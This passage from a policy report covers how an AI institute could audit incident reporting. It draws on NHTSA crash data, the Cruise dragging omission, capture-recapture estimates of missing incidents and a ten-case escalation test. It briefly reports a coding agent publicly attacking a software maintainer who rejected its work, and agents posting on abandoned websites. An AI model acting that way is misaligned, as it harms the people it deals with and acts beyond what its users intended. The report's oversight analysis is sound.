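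Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields from the public: the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA still sees them, but says the law forbids it to release confidential information to third parties, including state governments. An AI institute that relied on the public file could miss the software version and the written account, two of the things it most needs.

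The order does not require companies to report mileage either, so the counts do not show which system is more dangerous, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out. Better monitoring can also make a company look worse. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that manufacturers whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than those that rely on customers to tell them.

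### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, within the deadline, but its account ended when the car first stopped, leaving out the dragging that followed. The ten-day update, filed on 11 October, also left it out. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report under the Standing General Order on 3 November.

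On 3 October, before it filed the first report, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that showed the dragging. Earlier that day, employees had tried to play the video in a call with NHTSA, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing, and their spoken summary did not mention it. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had requested.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also had to report its mileage, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years, which gave NHTSA some of the information that the general order does not collect. In November 2024 Cruise admitted providing a false record to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal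 Investigation*. California's utilities regulator had separately fined it $112,500, as SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reports.

Cruise's first report would have passed a check for lateness or empty fields. Only a comparison with the underlying evidence exposed the problem, and this led Cruise to review its earlier reports and amend four more.

An AI institute should check a random sample of incident reports for serious omissions. Each month its staff could pick five reports, including some about minor events, obtain the original logs and compare the two. If 60 checks in a year found no serious omissions, the institute could be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of all reports had one. Companies should not know in advance which reports the institute will check.

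### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Checking reports does not reveal incidents that nobody reported, but an institute can estimate their number by comparing two lists of incidents. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations when they cannot catch every animal.

Suppose companies report 120 incidents in a year, regulators hold records of 80, and 30 appear in both lists. Companies therefore reported 30 of the regulators' 80 incidents, or 37.5%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 120 reports are 37.5% of the total:

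120 × 80 / 30 = 320

The two lists contain 120 + 80 − 30 = 170 different incidents, about 53% of the estimated total, so roughly 150 are missing from both. With only 30 matches, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere between about 240 and 390.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that an incident's presence in one does not affect its chance of being in the other. Severe incidents usually break this assumption. Both the company and the regulator are likely to learn of a death, but both may miss a minor error. Severe cases therefore make up much of the overlap, which makes companies look better at reporting than they are and makes the estimated total too small.

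In the invented figures below, the lists are the same size as before and have the same overlap, but the true total is 500.

| | True number | Reported by companies | Held by regulators | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| Minor | 400 | 60 | 40 | 6 |
| All | 500 | 120 | 80 | 30 |

Calculating each severity level separately gives the right answer of 60 × 40 / 24 = 100 severe incidents and 60 × 40 / 6 = 400 minor ones. But six matches are too few to rely on, because two more would cut the estimate of minor incidents from 400 to 300.

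Other errors make the estimated total too large. If staff failed to recognise 10 of the original 30 matches, the estimate would rise from 320 to 480. A rule that lets companies report only once, though otherwise sensible, can also inflate the estimate. If a bank that has told the FCA need not tell the institute, few incidents will appear in both lists. But if regulators' records are mostly copies of company reports, the lists will overlap almost completely and nothing will seem to be missing. The institute should compare sources that pick up incidents independently, such as developers' own monitoring and complaints from hospital staff.

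Road safety researchers have long compared lists in this way. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) cites a New Zealand study in which police records included fewer than two-thirds of the vehicle occupants hospitalised after crashes. In Scotland, 45% of hospital admissions for road injuries were missing from police records. The paper also cites a warning that comparisons can mislead when the organisations keeping the lists have different purposes, as a medical regulator and an AI developer do.

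The second source also has to record whether AI was involved. Texas police can record automation on their crash forms, but they recorded it for only 0.23% of vehicles in crashes between March 2023 and July 2024, according to *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024). Insurance industry estimates suggest the true share is far higher. Hospital records would also miss AI involvement if the form had no question about it.

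News reports are a poor second source for checking whether the access works. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database, which relies on the press, with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing automated vehicles. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22. The correlation between the two counts was only 0.123, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. News reports can still reveal individual cases that companies missed.

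No comparison can count incidents that neither source could have noticed. For example, if neither developers nor regulators look for agents posting on abandoned websites, cases like the German wiki will be missing from both lists and from the estimate.

### A test on ten incidents

An institute may receive a report and still fail to recognise that it matters. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a set of criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tried them on ten cases. The eight criteria ask:

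1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing laws exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or loss of the developer's control? If so, escalate at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
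6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Has it caused permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

In the test, assessors escalated five incidents, including a Russian influence operation and a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude. They escalated two of the five only because they grouped many small harms together. Two other incidents led to a lower-level alert: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work. The assessors discarded three others.

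| Incident | Result | Why it was missed, or nearly missed | What the deciding body lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discarded | Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved | Evidence of what help, if any, AI gave |
| Military AI used to choose targets | Discarded | Existing laws exclude military uses | Legal scope, more than data |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discarded | AI might have revealed the danger but did not cause it | A criterion for missed warnings |
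| Sexualised deepfakes made with Grok | Escalated | Each image alone fell below the severity threshold | Totals across thousands of users |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalated | No single conversation marked the start of the harm | Comparable figures from several developers, collected continuously |

Some of the discards may be correct. A country might reasonably leave military systems to its defence ministry, and the ricin case might have had nothing to do with AI. The last two results are also less certain, because Gomez and colleagues report that neither incident reached the required severity in any single category of harm on their measured scale, so escalating them required some judgement. The researchers chose only ten cases and applied their own criteria, so the test can show how a system fails but not how often.

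Their more important finding is that information about a single incident may be split between organisations. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but never learn whether anyone was harmed, while a hospital or police force may see the harm without knowing that a model was involved. Combining developers' data would help but would not always be enough, because intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian operation without data from AI systems.

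For harms with no clear start or end, Gomez and colleagues recommend copying banks, which track fraud losses and escalate when the losses exceed a set limit. The regular feeds of counts suggested for companies could support this, but only if developers used the same categories. OpenAI and Anthropic now measure psychological risks differently and publish occasional snapshots, so each in effect sets its own baseline.

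An institute could run a similar test every year on ten public incidents chosen by someone outside the institute. For each incident, staff would record whether the institute had received a report, when it arrived, what was missing and whether anyone had acted on it. OpenAI's warning in May 2026 would be a good first case, because a system that delivered only reports of confirmed harm would miss it.

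### What to publish each year

An institute should publish six measures, but companies, regulators and the institute itself could manipulate all of them.

| Measure | How someone could game it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the event to the institute | Give the date of discovery as the date of the event, or send many trivial reports quickly | Take dates from logs, and publish severe incidents separately |
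| Share of reports complete enough to analyse | Fill boxes with "unknown" or standard phrases, or lower the standard for "complete" | Have outsiders try to reconstruct a sample of events |
| Share of reports from deployers | Persuade one hospital group to send hundreds of minor reports | Publish the number of organisations reporting, by sector |
| Requests refused | Avoid difficult requests, or delay an answer without formally refusing | Publish all requests, including late and partial answers |
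| Warnings issued | Split one warning into five, or issue vague ones | Count only warnings that name a product or fault and recommend an action |
| Changes made as a result | Credit the institute with an update the company had already planned | Ask for dated evidence, and test the product again |

The first measure should separate the time before anyone noticed an incident from the time taken to report it. A single figure for the false police tip would make Anthropic look slow to report, when most of the delay came before it found the incident.

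Deployers' share of reports can also rise because developers send fewer. If developers sent 80 reports and deployers sent 20, deployers' share would be 20%. If developers then sent only 30 and deployers again sent 20, it would rise to 40%. The institute should publish the numbers behind every percentage.

Changes that result from the institute's investigations are the most important sign that access works, and the hardest to measure. They could include a repaired model, a clearer warning on a hospital screen or a new question on a regulator's form. The institute should not set a target for the number of changes, because some useful investigations will conclude that none is necessary. It could instead publish a short account of each serious case, with the recommendation, the company's response and the result of a repeat test six months later.

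Someone outside the institute should check the figures, since the institute has an interest in looking successful. In the UK the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, could review them every two or three years. It would need access to the confidential records, including requests that staff drafted but never sent.
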